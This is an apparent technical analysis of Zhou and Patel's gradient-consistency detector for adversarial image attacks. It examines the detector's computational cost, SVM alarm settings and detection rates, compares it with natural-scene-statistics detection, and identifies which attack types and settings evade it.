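The angles explain the difference. Along the whole path, the gradient turns by about 37°, then 16°, then 7°. The original probe covers the 37° and 16° turns, while the later one covers only the 16° and 7° turns. Both parameters change in the direction that Zhou and Patel report for attacked images.

The average off-diagonal cosine rises from 0.79 to 0.96, while σ grows more than fivefold. This difference is a property of the exponential function. When A is 1, a cosine of 0.98 between neighbours corresponds to a σ of about 50, and a cosine of 0.99 to about 100. Small differences in the cosines are therefore easy to see in σ, but small errors are magnified too, so σ is least reliable when the gradients are already very steady.

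### The sequel attack effect

The later start in the toy example imitates the sequel attack effect, in which the probe continues an earlier attack of the same kind and its gradients are steadier. Zhou and Patel compare the matrix from a short probe of an attacked image to a small block further down the diagonal of one of their 48-step matrices for clean images. They compare estimating the attacker's budget to finding that block's position.

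The toy example assumes that the attacker and the detector follow the same path. Unlike the probe, a real attacker may start from a random point or use momentum, and knows the true label. In Zhou and Patel's experiments, the attacks also ran for 100 iterations, while the probe takes six steps. The sequel attack effect is thus an empirical claim that an attacked image responds much as if the probe had started late, even though the two paths differ. Zhou and Patel's matrices for PGD, MIM and APGD do resemble those for BIM.

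### Counting the backward passes

Almost all of the computing time goes into the Jacobians, and very little into computing the cosines and fitting the curve. Each row of a Jacobian is the gradient of a single logit and takes one backward pass. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), which uses Jacobians to train networks rather than to detect attacks, also counts one backward pass per output.

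Forward-mode differentiation can instead compute the input Jacobian one column at a time. The Jacobian has one column per pixel value, which means 3,072 columns for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for an ImageNet image of the usual size. Building it by rows takes far less computation in both cases.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes for one Jacobian | 10 | 1,000 |
| Backward passes for seven Jacobians | 70 | 7,000 |
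| Test images used | 10,000 | 512 |
| Backward passes for one set of test images | 700,000 | 3,584,000 |
| Storage for seven full Jacobians (32-bit numbers) | 0.86 MB | 4.2 GB |

The six probe steps also need loss gradients, which the detector can compute from the Jacobian at the same point instead of running six more backward passes. Croce and Hein's formula gives the loss gradient as a weighted sum of the logit gradients, which are the rows of that Jacobian.

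Ordinary classification needs one forward pass and no backward passes. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) explains that a backward pass takes the same order of time as a forward pass, though in practice it can take several times as long. Even if the two took equally long, the detector would need about 77 times as much computation as ordinary classification for ten classes, and about 7,000 times as much for 1,000.

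A 100-step attack takes about 100 backward passes, whatever the number of classes. Checking a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes slightly less computation than attacking it, while checking an ImageNet image takes about 70 times as much as attacking it. The defender also has to check every clean image, although Zhou and Patel argue that an attacker who also tried to evade the detector would need much more computation.

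Zhou and Patel measured 0.187 seconds to compute one Jacobian of a ten-class ResNet-18 on an Nvidia Titan Xp, a graphics card from 2017. Seven Jacobians would take about 1.3 seconds, so one pass over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 3.6 hours on one card. Their main test used the clean images and 20 attacked versions of them (five attacks at four budgets), which would take about 76 hours in total.

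These times are only a rough guide. The published script times the network's first computation on the graphics card, which often includes one-off start-up work, so later Jacobians may well be faster. Newer hardware would also shorten the times. The script uses an untrained network and one random image, but this should not matter much because the amount of arithmetic is the same.

Zhou and Patel give no time for ImageNet. If the time per row stayed the same, 1,000 classes would take about 131 seconds per image, or almost 19 hours for 512 images. The true time is probably higher, since ResNet-152 is a much larger network and its input images have 49 times as many pixels. Zhou and Patel say they could not run the method on the full ImageNet data with two Titan Xp cards, so they used 512 test images.

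Zhou and Patel also describe the method as "light-weighted", meaning that it needs no second neural network, but it requires a lot of computation. An investigator with a few dozen suspicious images could easily wait a second or even several minutes for each, but a service that classifies thousands of ImageNet-sized images per second could not run it on every input.

### Possible savings

Zhou and Patel do not report testing faster versions. The reductions in computation below follow from the mathematics or from work on other tasks, so their effect on this detector's speed and detection rates is unknown.

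Batching is the safest change, because it should give the same cosines apart from rounding. PyTorch, the library the timing script uses, normally calls its gradient routine once for each row of a Jacobian. An optional setting batches all the rows into one call, but the script leaves it off. PyTorch's older documentation calls this setting experimental and warns that it performs poorly in some cases. The newer documentation recommends torch.func.jacrev instead, as faster and less experimental.

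*Theseus* (2022), which presents a library for nonlinear optimisation, reports that vectorised Jacobians took about 15 milliseconds on a problem of aligning pairs of images, with 128 examples in a batch. The next fastest method took about 337 milliseconds, or 22 times as long. Memory use fell from about 9.6 GB to 1.2 GB. The detector could gain much less, because the slower method also computed the derivatives of each example's output with respect to every other example's input and then discarded them. The timing script already avoids this waste by processing one image at a time.

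The detector could also batch across probe points. It would first run the six probe steps with ordinary loss gradients, then put all seven points through the network together. Each logit depends only on its own image when the network is in test mode, so one backward pass per class, from the sum of the seven logits, gives all seven gradients. A CIFAR-10 image would then need six small backward passes for the probe and ten larger ones for the Jacobians, instead of 70 small ones.

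Batching does not reduce the arithmetic. It saves time mainly when a small network leaves much of the graphics card idle, so it should help more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks*, note that computing the rows in parallel saves time but uses more memory. The detector can use less memory by handling the classes one at a time. It needs only the current class's seven gradients to compute that class's table, and can discard them unless the table has the highest mean so far. For ImageNet, those seven gradients take about 4 MB, compared with 4.2 GB for seven full Jacobians.

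Leaving out classes would reduce the computation much more. With ten classes instead of 1,000, an ImageNet image would need 70 backward passes for its Jacobians, the same number as a CIFAR-10 image. The least likely class and the few most likely ones would be good candidates, since the probe pushes these logits hardest. But the ARC matrix comes from whichever class has the steadiest gradients, and Zhou and Patel do not report which classes these usually are. If it is often a class in the middle of the ranking, a short list would miss it. The defender would have to refit the classifier in any case, because the highest mean among ten classes is usually lower than the highest among 1,000.

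A two-stage search avoids choosing the classes in advance. The detector could compute full Jacobians only at the first and last probe points, keep the ten classes whose gradients agree best there, and compute only those ten gradients at each of the other five points. That takes 2,050 backward passes instead of 7,000, not counting those for the probe steps. The search could still miss the class whose gradients agree best across all seven points, but it would at least consider all 1,000 classes.

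Random projections are another way to estimate the cosines. A forward-mode product with a direction u gives the dot product of u with the gradient of every logit at once. If the detector uses the same 100 random directions at all seven probe points, it can estimate the cosines for every class from 700 products. For a true cosine of 0.9, the typical error would be about 0.02. Balestriero and Baraniuk compute these products in ReLU networks by running the network a second time while holding each unit in the state it had for the original input. Across 13 architectures, their method was on average twice as fast as the best alternative. Choosing the highest of 1,000 estimates would favour classes whose errors happened to be positive, so the detector should recompute the leading candidates exactly.

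The simplest way to reduce the computation would be to shorten the probe. With T = 2, the detector needs three Jacobians instead of seven, a 57% reduction. The toy example shows that three points can be enough to reveal a difference, though real gradients are much noisier. Zhou and Patel chose T = 6 to get a clear picture, so a defender has good reason to try smaller values before anything more elaborate.

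## Setting the alarm and reading the detection rates

The ARC vector describes how steady a model's gradients are around one image. Zhou and Patel train a small classifier to learn from examples which values are suspicious. With false alarms on about 1.5–2% of clean images, their detector catches most attacks with a budget of 16/255 and almost none with a budget of 2/255.

### From two numbers to a decision

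Every image becomes a point in a plane, with A on one axis and σ on the other. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups of points and tries to leave a wide gap on both sides of it. Zhou and Patel use a version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary curve. For a new point v, it computes

score(v) = b + Σ cᵢ · exp(−γ |v − vᵢ|²), summed over the training points vᵢ,

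and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. Training sets the constant b and the weights cᵢ, which are positive or zero for attacked examples and negative or zero for clean ones. The constant γ controls how far the influence of each example reaches. Far from all the training points, every exponential is close to zero and the score is roughly b, so the SVM gives the same answer for any sufficiently unusual point.

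The distance |v − vᵢ| gives a one-unit change in A the same weight as a one-unit change in σ. In the two-pixel example, σ rose by about 20 between the clean and the attacked case, while A fell by 0.02. A defender should therefore rescale both numbers to a similar spread before training, or A will have almost no effect on the SVM's output.

Zhou and Patel train four SVMs for each model, one for each attack budget (2, 4, 8 and 16/255). They pick 50 training images at random and attack them with BIM at each budget, so each SVM learns from 50 clean images and 50 attacked ones. They say that ten images of each kind may be too few, and that using more than roughly 200 examples in total brings little improvement.

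### Known and unknown budgets

A defender who knows the attacker's budget can use the SVM trained for it. This is rarely the case in practice, so Zhou and Patel also run all four SVMs on the same ARC vector. Each one outputs 1 for "attacked" or 0 for "clean", and the detector adds up the outputs:

k = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄.

If k, the sum of the SVM outputs, is 0, the image passes. Any other value triggers an alarm, so one positive SVM output is enough. The sum also gives an estimate of the attacker's budget, 2ᵏ/255.

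Unlike the alarm, the budget estimate assumes that an image that crosses the boundary for 16/255 also crosses the other three boundaries. This should hold because the ARC vectors of attacked images move further from those of clean images as the budget grows. The SVM outputs for such an image then add up to 4, which gives the correct estimate of 16/255. But in the ResNet-18 tests, the SVMs for 2/255 and 4/255 flagged almost no images, clean or attacked. The sum could rarely exceed 2, so even an attack at 16/255 that both of the other SVMs caught got an estimate of 4/255.

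Zhou and Patel report average errors in the estimated attack budget of 1.53 steps for ResNet-18, 1.50 for ResNet-152 and 1.16 for the Swin Transformer, on a scale from k = 0 to k = 4. Always answering 4/255 would give an average error of 1.2 if clean images and the four budgets count equally, an assumption consistent with the reported figures. Zhou and Patel reasonably say that the estimate need not be precise, because one correct alarm already counts as a detection, but given these errors it seems better to ignore the estimate altogether.

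### Choosing the false positive rate

The false positive rate depends on how heavily the training penalises mistakes on clean images. Suppose an SVM could place its boundary in one of three positions, with 50 clean and 50 attacked training images:

| Boundary | Clean images flagged | Attacked images missed | Total penalty, clean weight 1 | Total penalty, clean weight 10 | Total penalty, clean weight 20 |
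|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the clean images | 5 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 105 |
| Further away | 1 | 15 | 16 | 25 | 35 |
| Furthest away | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With equal weights, the first boundary has the lowest penalty. The second is best if a mistake on a clean image counts ten times as much, and the third if it counts twenty times as much. Real SVM training also considers how far each point lies on the wrong side, but raising the weight on clean images still reduces false alarms and lets more attacks through.

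When clean and attacked images overlap heavily, a high weight on clean images can make the SVM stop flagging anything. Suppose the best available boundary catches 12 of 50 attacked images and wrongly flags 10 clean ones. With a clean weight of 10, its penalty is 138, while an SVM that flags nothing has a penalty of 50. This probably explains why the ResNet-18 SVMs for 2/255 and 4/255 had detection and false positive rates of 0.0%. These rates show that the ARC vector contains too little information about small attacks to be useful at such a strict setting, though it may still contain some.

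On ResNet-18, the four SVMs together flagged 1.5% of clean images, the same rate as the SVM for 8/255 alone. The SVM for 16/255 flagged 1.1%, so the SVM for 8/255 must also have flagged almost all of those images. If each of the four SVMs had flagged a different 1.5% of clean images, the combined rate would have been 6%.

Fifty clean images may be enough to train an SVM, but they are too few to set its false positive rate. At a true rate of 1.5%, an SVM has a 47% chance of raising no false alarm on 50 new clean images. At a true rate of 5%, the chance is still 8%. A defender needs about 2,300 clean images to measure a rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence.

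These images need no labels, since the probe uses the model's least likely class. But the outside investigators Zhou and Patel have in mind could have difficulty collecting them, since they may get only a few dozen reference images from the owner of a private dataset. Computing 2,300 ARC vectors on ImageNet would also take more than three days on one of Zhou and Patel's graphics cards, based on the earlier time estimate. Zhou and Patel do not say which images they used to tune the weights. If they used the test images, a newly installed detector's false positive rates could be less well controlled than theirs.

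### What the detector caught

Zhou and Patel trained the SVMs only on BIM images and tested them on BIM, PGD, MIM, APGD and AutoAttack. The averages over these five attacks, with the false positive rate in brackets, were:

| Model and dataset | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 35.4% (1.5%) | 80.4% (1.1%) | 31.8% (1.5%) |
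| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.0% (0.0%) | 3.2% (1.4%) | 13.2% (1.4%) | 76.3% (1.4%) | 24.6% (1.6%) |
| Swin Transformer, ImageNet | 2.6% (1.6%) | 10.2% (2.0%) | 55.5% (2.0%) | 84.7% (0.2%) | 40.1% (2.0%) |

The detector works well only at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, it misses about two thirds of the attacks on ResNet-18 and almost nine in ten on ResNet-152. It performs best on the Swin Transformer at every budget, which Zhou and Patel attribute to that model's quicker transition from non-linear to linear behaviour during an attack.

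The small attacks that the detector missed still defeated the classifier. On ResNet-152, attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of them. On the Swin Transformer, accuracy fell to 1.7%, and the detection rate of 2.6% was barely above the false positive rate. An attacker who chose a small budget just to make the change harder to see would therefore get past the detector without knowing it existed.

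The last column, where the budget is unknown, covers attacks at all four budgets in equal shares, so half of them are at 2/255 or 4/255. This mix, rather than the defender's not knowing the budget, explains why the rate on ResNet-18 falls from 80.4% at 16/255 to 31.8%. If the defender knew each budget and used only the matching SVM, the average would be 29.0%, slightly lower than with all four SVMs. For ResNet-152, the average is 23.2% with the matching SVM and 24.6% with all four; for the Swin Transformer, it is 38.3% and 40.1%. Running all four SVMs helps because one of them may catch an image that the matching SVM misses.

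A defender who expects a different mix of attacks can reweight the rates. If 80% of attacks on the Swin Transformer had a budget of 8/255 and the rest 16/255, the matching SVMs would catch 0.8 × 55.5% + 0.2 × 84.7%, or about 61%, of them. Zhou and Patel suggest similar weighting across types of attack, whose detection rates differ considerably on the ImageNet models.

The ImageNet rates are also less precise than they look. With 512 clean test images, a false positive rate of 1.6% means eight false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 3.1%. The 0.2% for the Swin Transformer at 16/255 is a single image. The CIFAR-10 rates come from 10,000 images, so they are much more precise, but only for the particular SVMs that Zhou and Patel trained. Another random choice of 50 training images could produce different boundaries, and the reported figures don't measure that variation.

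### How often an alarm is right

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the image has been attacked. This depends on the detection rate D and the false positive rate F, and also on the share π of all inputs that are attacked:

share of alarms that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 1% of inputs to ResNet-18 are attacked, with the four budgets equally common. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are attacked and 9,900 are clean. With a detection rate of 31.8% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, the detector flags about 32 attacked images and 149 clean ones, and misses the other 68 attacks. Only about 18% of its 181 alarms are correct. The same calculation gives 13% for ResNet-152 and 17% for the Swin Transformer.

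If one input in 1,000 is attacked, about 2% of the detector's alarms on ResNet-18 are correct. This rises to 70% if one in ten is attacked and 95% if half are. The detector is therefore much better suited to investigating images already under suspicion than to screening ordinary traffic. Even in an investigation, a pass is weak evidence that an image is clean, because the detector misses about two thirds of the attacks in this mix.

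ResNet-18's false positive rate would have to fall a long way, to about 0.3% with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be right when 1% of inputs are attacked. In practice, a stricter setting also misses more attacks. If all attacks on the Swin Transformer had a budget of 16/255 and the defender used the matching SVM, 81% of alarms would be right. But this figure uses a false positive rate estimated from one false alarm in 512 images. At a rate of 1.1%, about the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the share drops to 44%.

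False alarms also undermine Zhou and Patel's correction method, which relabels each flagged image as its least likely class. On ResNet-18, this raised average accuracy on attacked images from 9.1% to 29.9%. With 100 attacked images among 10,000, that corrects about 21 predictions. But the least likely class is almost certainly wrong for a clean image, so the method would also replace correct predictions with wrong ones for most of the 149 clean images that the detector flags by mistake. Automatic correction would reduce overall accuracy unless attacks made up at least about one input in 15. When attacks are rarer than that, it makes more sense to send flagged images to a person or a different check.

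### Comparison with natural scene statistics

Another way to detect attacks is to look at the image itself. Photographs share statistical regularities, called natural scene statistics (NSS), for example in how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies. Kherchouche, Hamidouche and Deforges (2020) proposed using them to detect adversarial examples, because attacks disturb them. Zhou and Patel tested a version that describes each image with 18 numbers. They trained its SVMs on the same number of images as their own, 50 clean and 50 attacked with BIM, and likewise added up the outputs of four SVMs.

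The next table gives the average detection rates over the five attacks on the ImageNet models:

| Model and detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, NSS | 2.4% | 18.9% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-152, gradient consistency | 0.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Swin Transformer, NSS | 4.9% | 16.4% | 35.3% | 33.9% | 35.8% |
| Swin Transformer, gradient consistency | 2.6% | 10.2% | 55.5% | 84.7% | 40.1% |

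Zhou and Patel acknowledge that NSS does better than gradient consistency at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. On ResNet-152, NSS also catches almost three times as many attacks at 8/255. When the budget is unknown, NSS does better on ResNet-152 against each of the five attacks, although its false positive rate is 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for gradient consistency. Gradient consistency does clearly better at 16/255 on both models, and at 8/255 on the Swin Transformer.

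NSS failed on CIFAR-10. With the budget unknown, it flagged about 1.5% of attacked images and 2.5% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random. Zhou and Patel suggest that 100 examples may be too few for an SVM to learn from 18 numbers. CIFAR-10's small images may also contribute, since statistics computed from 1,024 pixels are noisier than those from about 50,000.

NSS also shows signs of poor training on ImageNet. It detects no more attacks at 16/255 than at 8/255. Zhou and Patel attribute this to its lack of information about the network's gradients, but a badly placed decision boundary seems a likelier cause, because a larger change to the pixels should disturb the image's statistics more. For MIM on ResNet-152, the detection rate falls from 41.4% at 8/255 to 9.1% at 16/255. An RBF SVM can behave like this when new points lie far from its training examples, as strong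 MIM attacks might when all the attacked training examples come from BIM.

The results of combining the SVMs support the same conclusion. On ResNet-152, the NSS SVM trained for the attack's budget caught 22.9% of attacks on average, while all four NSS SVMs together caught 34.7%. The SVMs trained for other budgets evidently caught many images that the matching one missed. Part of this gain comes from a higher false positive rate, but combining the gradient consistency SVMs added only 1.4 percentage points.

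The comparison is fair if a defender has only 50 clean images, since a detector that uses two well-chosen numbers then has an advantage over one that uses 18. But it doesn't fairly test how well NSS could work with more data. Zhou and Patel say that they reduced NSS's training set for the comparison, and that gradient consistency gains little beyond 200 examples. NSS would probably gain more, and adding examples takes less computation because it needs no Jacobians. A better comparison would train both detectors on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images and show how their detection rates change.

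The two detectors might also work well together, since they use different evidence and do best at different budgets. Flagging an input when either detector raises an alarm would give a detection rate of at least 34.7% on ResNet-152 with the budget unknown, and a false positive rate of at most 3.6%. Zhou and Patel do not report testing a combination.

### Versions, code and replication

Zhou and Patel posted their paper in May 2022 and revised it that November. In February 2026, its public listing showed only these two versions and no journal publication. There appear to be no public reviews or independent replications. The paper refers to supplementary code for the experimental details, but only the short timing script printed in the appendix seems to be public. Later work on NSS is easier to check because Kherchouche, Hamidouche and Fezza (2021) released their source code. They combined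 detection with denoising and tested the result in black-box, gray-box and white-box settings.

All the detection rates for gradient consistency therefore come from one team. For a partial replication on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean test images and BIM at the four budgets, a graphics card like Zhou and Patel's could compute all the training and test vectors in about two hours. Repeating the training with several sets of 50 images would add only a few minutes per set and would show how much the rates depend on which images the defender has.

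## Which attacks and which models show the signature

Zhou and Patel's detector works best against attacks that closely resemble its own probe. They give five conditions that must all hold for the sequel attack effect to appear reliably:

- The attack takes many projected gradient steps.
- It uses the target model's own gradient.
- The attack and the probe measure the perturbation budget in the same norm.
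- The attack and the probe use the same loss.
- The labels they use, if any, are related.

An attack that breaks one of these conditions leaves the image at a poorly matched starting point, so the probe restarts the attack instead of continuing it. Zhou and Patel tested this by running their usual SVMs on 11 other attacks and two kinds of random noise. The table gives the detection rate with the budget unknown and, in brackets, the share of images that the model still classified correctly. The false positive rates were 1.5% for ResNet-18, 1.6% for ResNet-152 and 2.0% for the Swin Transformer.

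| Attack | Main difference from the probe | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152, ImageNet | Swin Transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | None | 30.9% (10.1%) | 30.6% (0.0%) | 49.1% (1.5%) |
| BIM under L2 | Norm | 49.9% (2.6%) | 3.5% (0.2%) | 1.0% (1.4%) |
| BIM with DLR loss | Loss | 2.1% (10.5%) | 18.9% (0.0%) | 27.5% (1.8%) |
| FGSM | Single step | 3.4% (30.3%) | 18.6% (8.4%) | 27.1% (44.9%) |
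| Carlini–Wagner | Norm and loss | 1.2% (0.0%) | 2.3% (0.0%) | 1.6% (0.0%) |
| FAB | Loss | 1.0% (10.6%) | 2.5% (9.2%) | 0.8% (9.4%) |
| FMN | Loss | 1.4% (8.8%) | 2.1% (0.0%) | 0.8% (0.0%) |
| DI-FGSM | Another model's gradient | 2.2% (42.9%) | 3.5% (27.9%) | 8.2% (67.2%) |
| TI-FGSM | Another model's gradient | 1.9% (59.4%) | 2.9% (40.0%) | 1.6% (72.3%) |
| NES | Estimated gradient | 4.7% (38.6%) | 3.1% (28.3%) | 1.6% (50.6%) |
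| SPSA | Estimated gradient | 3.0% (39.2%) | 3.1% (29.9%) | 2.7% (52.7%) |
| Square | No gradient | 1.6% (85.7%) | 2.1% (68.6%) | 10.2% (77.9%) |
| Gaussian noise | No attack | 1.7% (87.0%) | 2.7% (75.2%) | 3.1% (82.4%) |
| Uniform noise | No attack | 1.8% (86.6%) | 4.1% (73.6%) | 10.2% (81.8%) |

Most of these rates are close to the false positive rate, as the five conditions predict, but some are far from it. Several of the attacks also differ from the probe in more than one way.

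### The number of steps

FGSM takes a single step, and the detector almost always misses it on ResNet-18. On the two ImageNet models, however, the detection rate for FGSM is more than half the rate for BIM. Zhou and Patel write that only the Swin Transformer reacts to FGSM, and only slightly, but the 18.6% detection rate for ResNet-152 seems inconsistent with that.

They also varied the number of BIM steps on ResNet-18, with a budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 1.1%:

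| Steps | Detection rate | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 58.1% |
| 25 | 64.1% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| 15 | 49.3% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 33.1% | 0.2% | 20.1% |
| 8 | 22.4% | 0.7% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

After 15 steps, the model already misclassifies practically every image. The other 85 steps of a 100-step attack gain the attacker nothing and raise the detection rate by 30 percentage points. After five steps, the model misclassifies 96.3% of the images and the detector flags only 7.1%, so at least 89% are both misclassified and undetected. After 100 steps, that share is about 21%.

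This is a serious weakness, because an attacker could stop early just to save time. Zhou and Patel's main detection rates all come from 100-step attacks, while the original BIM took ten steps at a budget of 8/255, and Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps in one of their CIFAR-10 tests. The detector would probably do worse against such ordinary settings than its main results suggest.

Shorter attacks may be harder to detect partly because they change the image less. If the step size were 2/255, as in the probe, a pixel would need at least eight steps to reach the limit of 16/255. But this would not explain why detection keeps improving between 25 and 100 steps.

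### Gradients from another source

Attackers who can't compute the target model's gradients can use transfer attacks such as DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM, which use the gradients of a substitute model (here a ResNet-50) and rely on the finished image fooling the target too. The detector caught few of these attacks. Most of them failed to fool the Swin Transformer, which still classified about 70% of the images correctly, but on ResNet-152 they caused many mistakes that the detector missed.

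NES and SPSA follow the same steps as PGD but estimate the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. Such an estimate can be very rough. If an attacker averages over q random directions in an image with M pixel values, the typical cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is about

√(q / (q + M)).

With 100 directions, that is 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 for an ImageNet image. The attack can still make progress over many steps, but it follows a very different path from the probe's. By the same formula, more queries bring the estimate closer to the true gradient, so an NES attack that uses very many queries should start to leave the signature. The 4.7% detection rate on ResNet-18, about three times the false positive rate, could be an early sign of this.

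Square searches at random without using gradients. On ResNet-18, it left accuracy at 85.7%, barely lower than random noise did, so the test gives little evidence about whether a successful Square attack would leave the signature.

Random noise is not an attack, and on most models the detector correctly ignores it. The exception is uniform noise on the Swin Transformer, where the detector flagged 10.2% of images, five times its rate on clean ones. That figure is an average over four noise levels, and if all the extra alarms came from the strongest, the rate there would be about 35%. A defender whose ordinary images include grainy photographs should put some among the clean training examples.

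### Norm, loss and label

The detector caught 49.9% of L2 BIM attacks on ResNet-18, surprisingly a higher share than it caught of the L∞ attacks its probe was built to match. It caught almost none of the L2 BIM attacks on the ImageNet models. Zhou and Patel suggest that the norm matters less on CIFAR-10 because its images have fewer dimensions.

A simpler explanation for the low L2 detection rates on ImageNet may be that the attacks changed each value very little. Zhou and Patel list L2 budgets of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and presumably used them for BIM on both datasets. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 3.0 moves every value by about 14/255. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the same budget moves each by only about 2/255. The detector caught 0.0% of L∞ BIM attacks of that size on ResNet-152 and 4.1% on the Swin Transformer, so one would expect roughly the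 L2 rates seen on ImageNet even if the norm made no difference.

The L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 were also stronger than the L∞ ones, leaving accuracy at 2.6% instead of 10.1%. This may be why the detector caught more of them. Zhou and Patel could still separate clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images when they switched the probe to L2 as well, but they don't show that matching the attack's norm restores detection on ImageNet, where it had failed.

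The Carlini–Wagner, FAB and FMN attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and they use their own losses and update rules. Their near-zero detection rates are a problem for a defender, because Carlini–Wagner reduced all three models' accuracy to 0.0%. But these attacks differ from the probe in so many ways that the rates do not show which condition matters.

The test of the loss is cleaner, because only the loss changes. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss so that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged:

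DLR = −(z(y) − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the cat with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Using this loss in BIM cut the detection rate on ResNet-18 from 30.9% to 2.1%, although the attack was equally successful. On the ImageNet models, the rate fell by less than half. The signature returned on CIFAR-10 when the probe also used DLR, though Zhou and Patel show this only in plots and don't give detection rates.

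Part of the effect on the Swin Transformer may come from the probe's label. The least likely class was the true one for more than nine in ten flagged images with the usual cross-entropy loss, but for only about a fifth with DLR. Changing the attacker's loss therefore also made the probe's label less suitable. Some changes of loss matter less. An attack with a squared-error loss, which Zhou and Patel ran as a test of evasion, lowered detection on ResNet-152 only from 30.6% to 30.3%.

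The condition on labels is the loosest of the five because the probe can work with a wrong label, as it did on ResNet-152. Zhou and Patel require only a "relevant" label, a requirement that is difficult to test without a measure of relevance.

### Inferring details of the attack

Zhou and Patel use the five conditions to draw conclusions about the attacker. They argue that if the detector raises an alarm, the attack probably used iterative steps, the model's own gradient, the L∞ norm and the cross-entropy loss. The reliability of this inference depends on the model and on the alternatives.

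Suppose an image comes from one of two equally common attacks, L∞ BIM with cross-entropy loss or the same attack with DLR loss. If the detector raises an alarm, the probability that the attack used cross-entropy is about 94% on ResNet-18 but only 64% on the Swin Transformer, because the detector also flags many DLR attacks there. If the alternative is instead L2 BIM, the probability of L∞ after an alarm is 98% on the Swin Transformer but only 38% on ResNet-18.

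An investigator could instead run several probes, each with a different norm or loss, and look for the clearest signature. The CIFAR-10 plots suggest this could work, but each extra probe requires computing seven more Jacobians.

Recovering the true label is the most useful of these inferences. In Zhou and Patel's tests, relabelling flagged images as the least likely class raised the Swin Transformer's average accuracy from 0.4% to 36.7% across all five PGD-like attacks and four budgets. The detector flagged only 40.1% of the images, so the new label, chosen from 1,000 classes, was right about nine times in ten.

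The result depends heavily on the model. On ResNet-152, the correction raised average accuracy only from 0.0% to 0.1%. Zhou and Patel attribute this to a property of the network but don't say which property.

The correction's accuracy also depends on the attack. On the Swin Transformer at 16/255, it was right for essentially every flagged BIM, PGD or MIM image, but for only 78% of flagged APGD images. On ResNet-18, accuracy on flagged images rose from about 60% with ten BIM steps to 79% with 100, presumably because a longer attack pushes the true class further down the ranking.

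A defender can find out in advance whether label recovery will work by attacking a few dozen labelled images and counting how often the true class ends up last. This doesn't require computing any Jacobians.

### Recognising the type of attack

Because the signature is specific to PGD-like attacks, Zhou and Patel also use the detector to sort images already known to be adversarial, labeling an image "PGD-like" if it raises an alarm and "not PGD-like" otherwise. They reported accuracies of 74.2% for ResNet-18, 70.2% for ResNet-152 and 74.7% for the Swin Transformer on 14 equally large sets of attacked images.

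These figures are less impressive than they look because only five of the 14 sets came from PGD-like attacks, so always answering "not PGD-like" would score 9/14, or 64.3%. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it gives the two groups equal weight, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Always "not PGD-like" | Balanced accuracy | Share of alarms that are PGD-like |
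|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.2% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 89% |
| ResNet-152 | 70.2% | 64.3% | 60.1% | 75% |
| Swin Transformer | 74.7% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 79% |

An alarm is fairly good evidence of a PGD-like attack, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence against one, because the detector misses most PGD-like attacks. On ResNet-18, the probability that an attack is of another type rises only from 64% to 72% when the detector raises no alarm.

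The test also left out BIM under L2 and BIM with DLR, even though both repeatedly follow the model's gradient and project the result. Counting them as PGD-like would lower the balanced accuracy to 63.9%, 58.1% and 63.3%.

Neural networks trained for the task can identify attacks in much more detail. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, showed that an adversarial image can be traced to the algorithm that produced it, and that different algorithms affect different parts of the image and the network. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained networks to identify both the algorithm and its parameters. They reached 85.05% accuracy using JPEG compression to extract a fingerprint of the perturbation.

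*Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) reports even finer distinctions for attacks on a ResNet-50. Its network correctly identified 95.3% to 99.9% of the PGD images in each of four groups, which differed in step size and number of steps (8 or 16). It correctly labelled 97.7% of FGSM images made with the larger of two step sizes, but only 76.2% of those made with the smaller. It also misclassified 13.6% of clean images as attacked, which would be too many for routine screening.

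These results come from different data and different sets of attacks, so the accuracies are not directly comparable. Zhou and Patel's method is meant for people with only about 50 images. Someone who can collect thousands of attacked images would probably do better to train a network.

### Adversarially trained models

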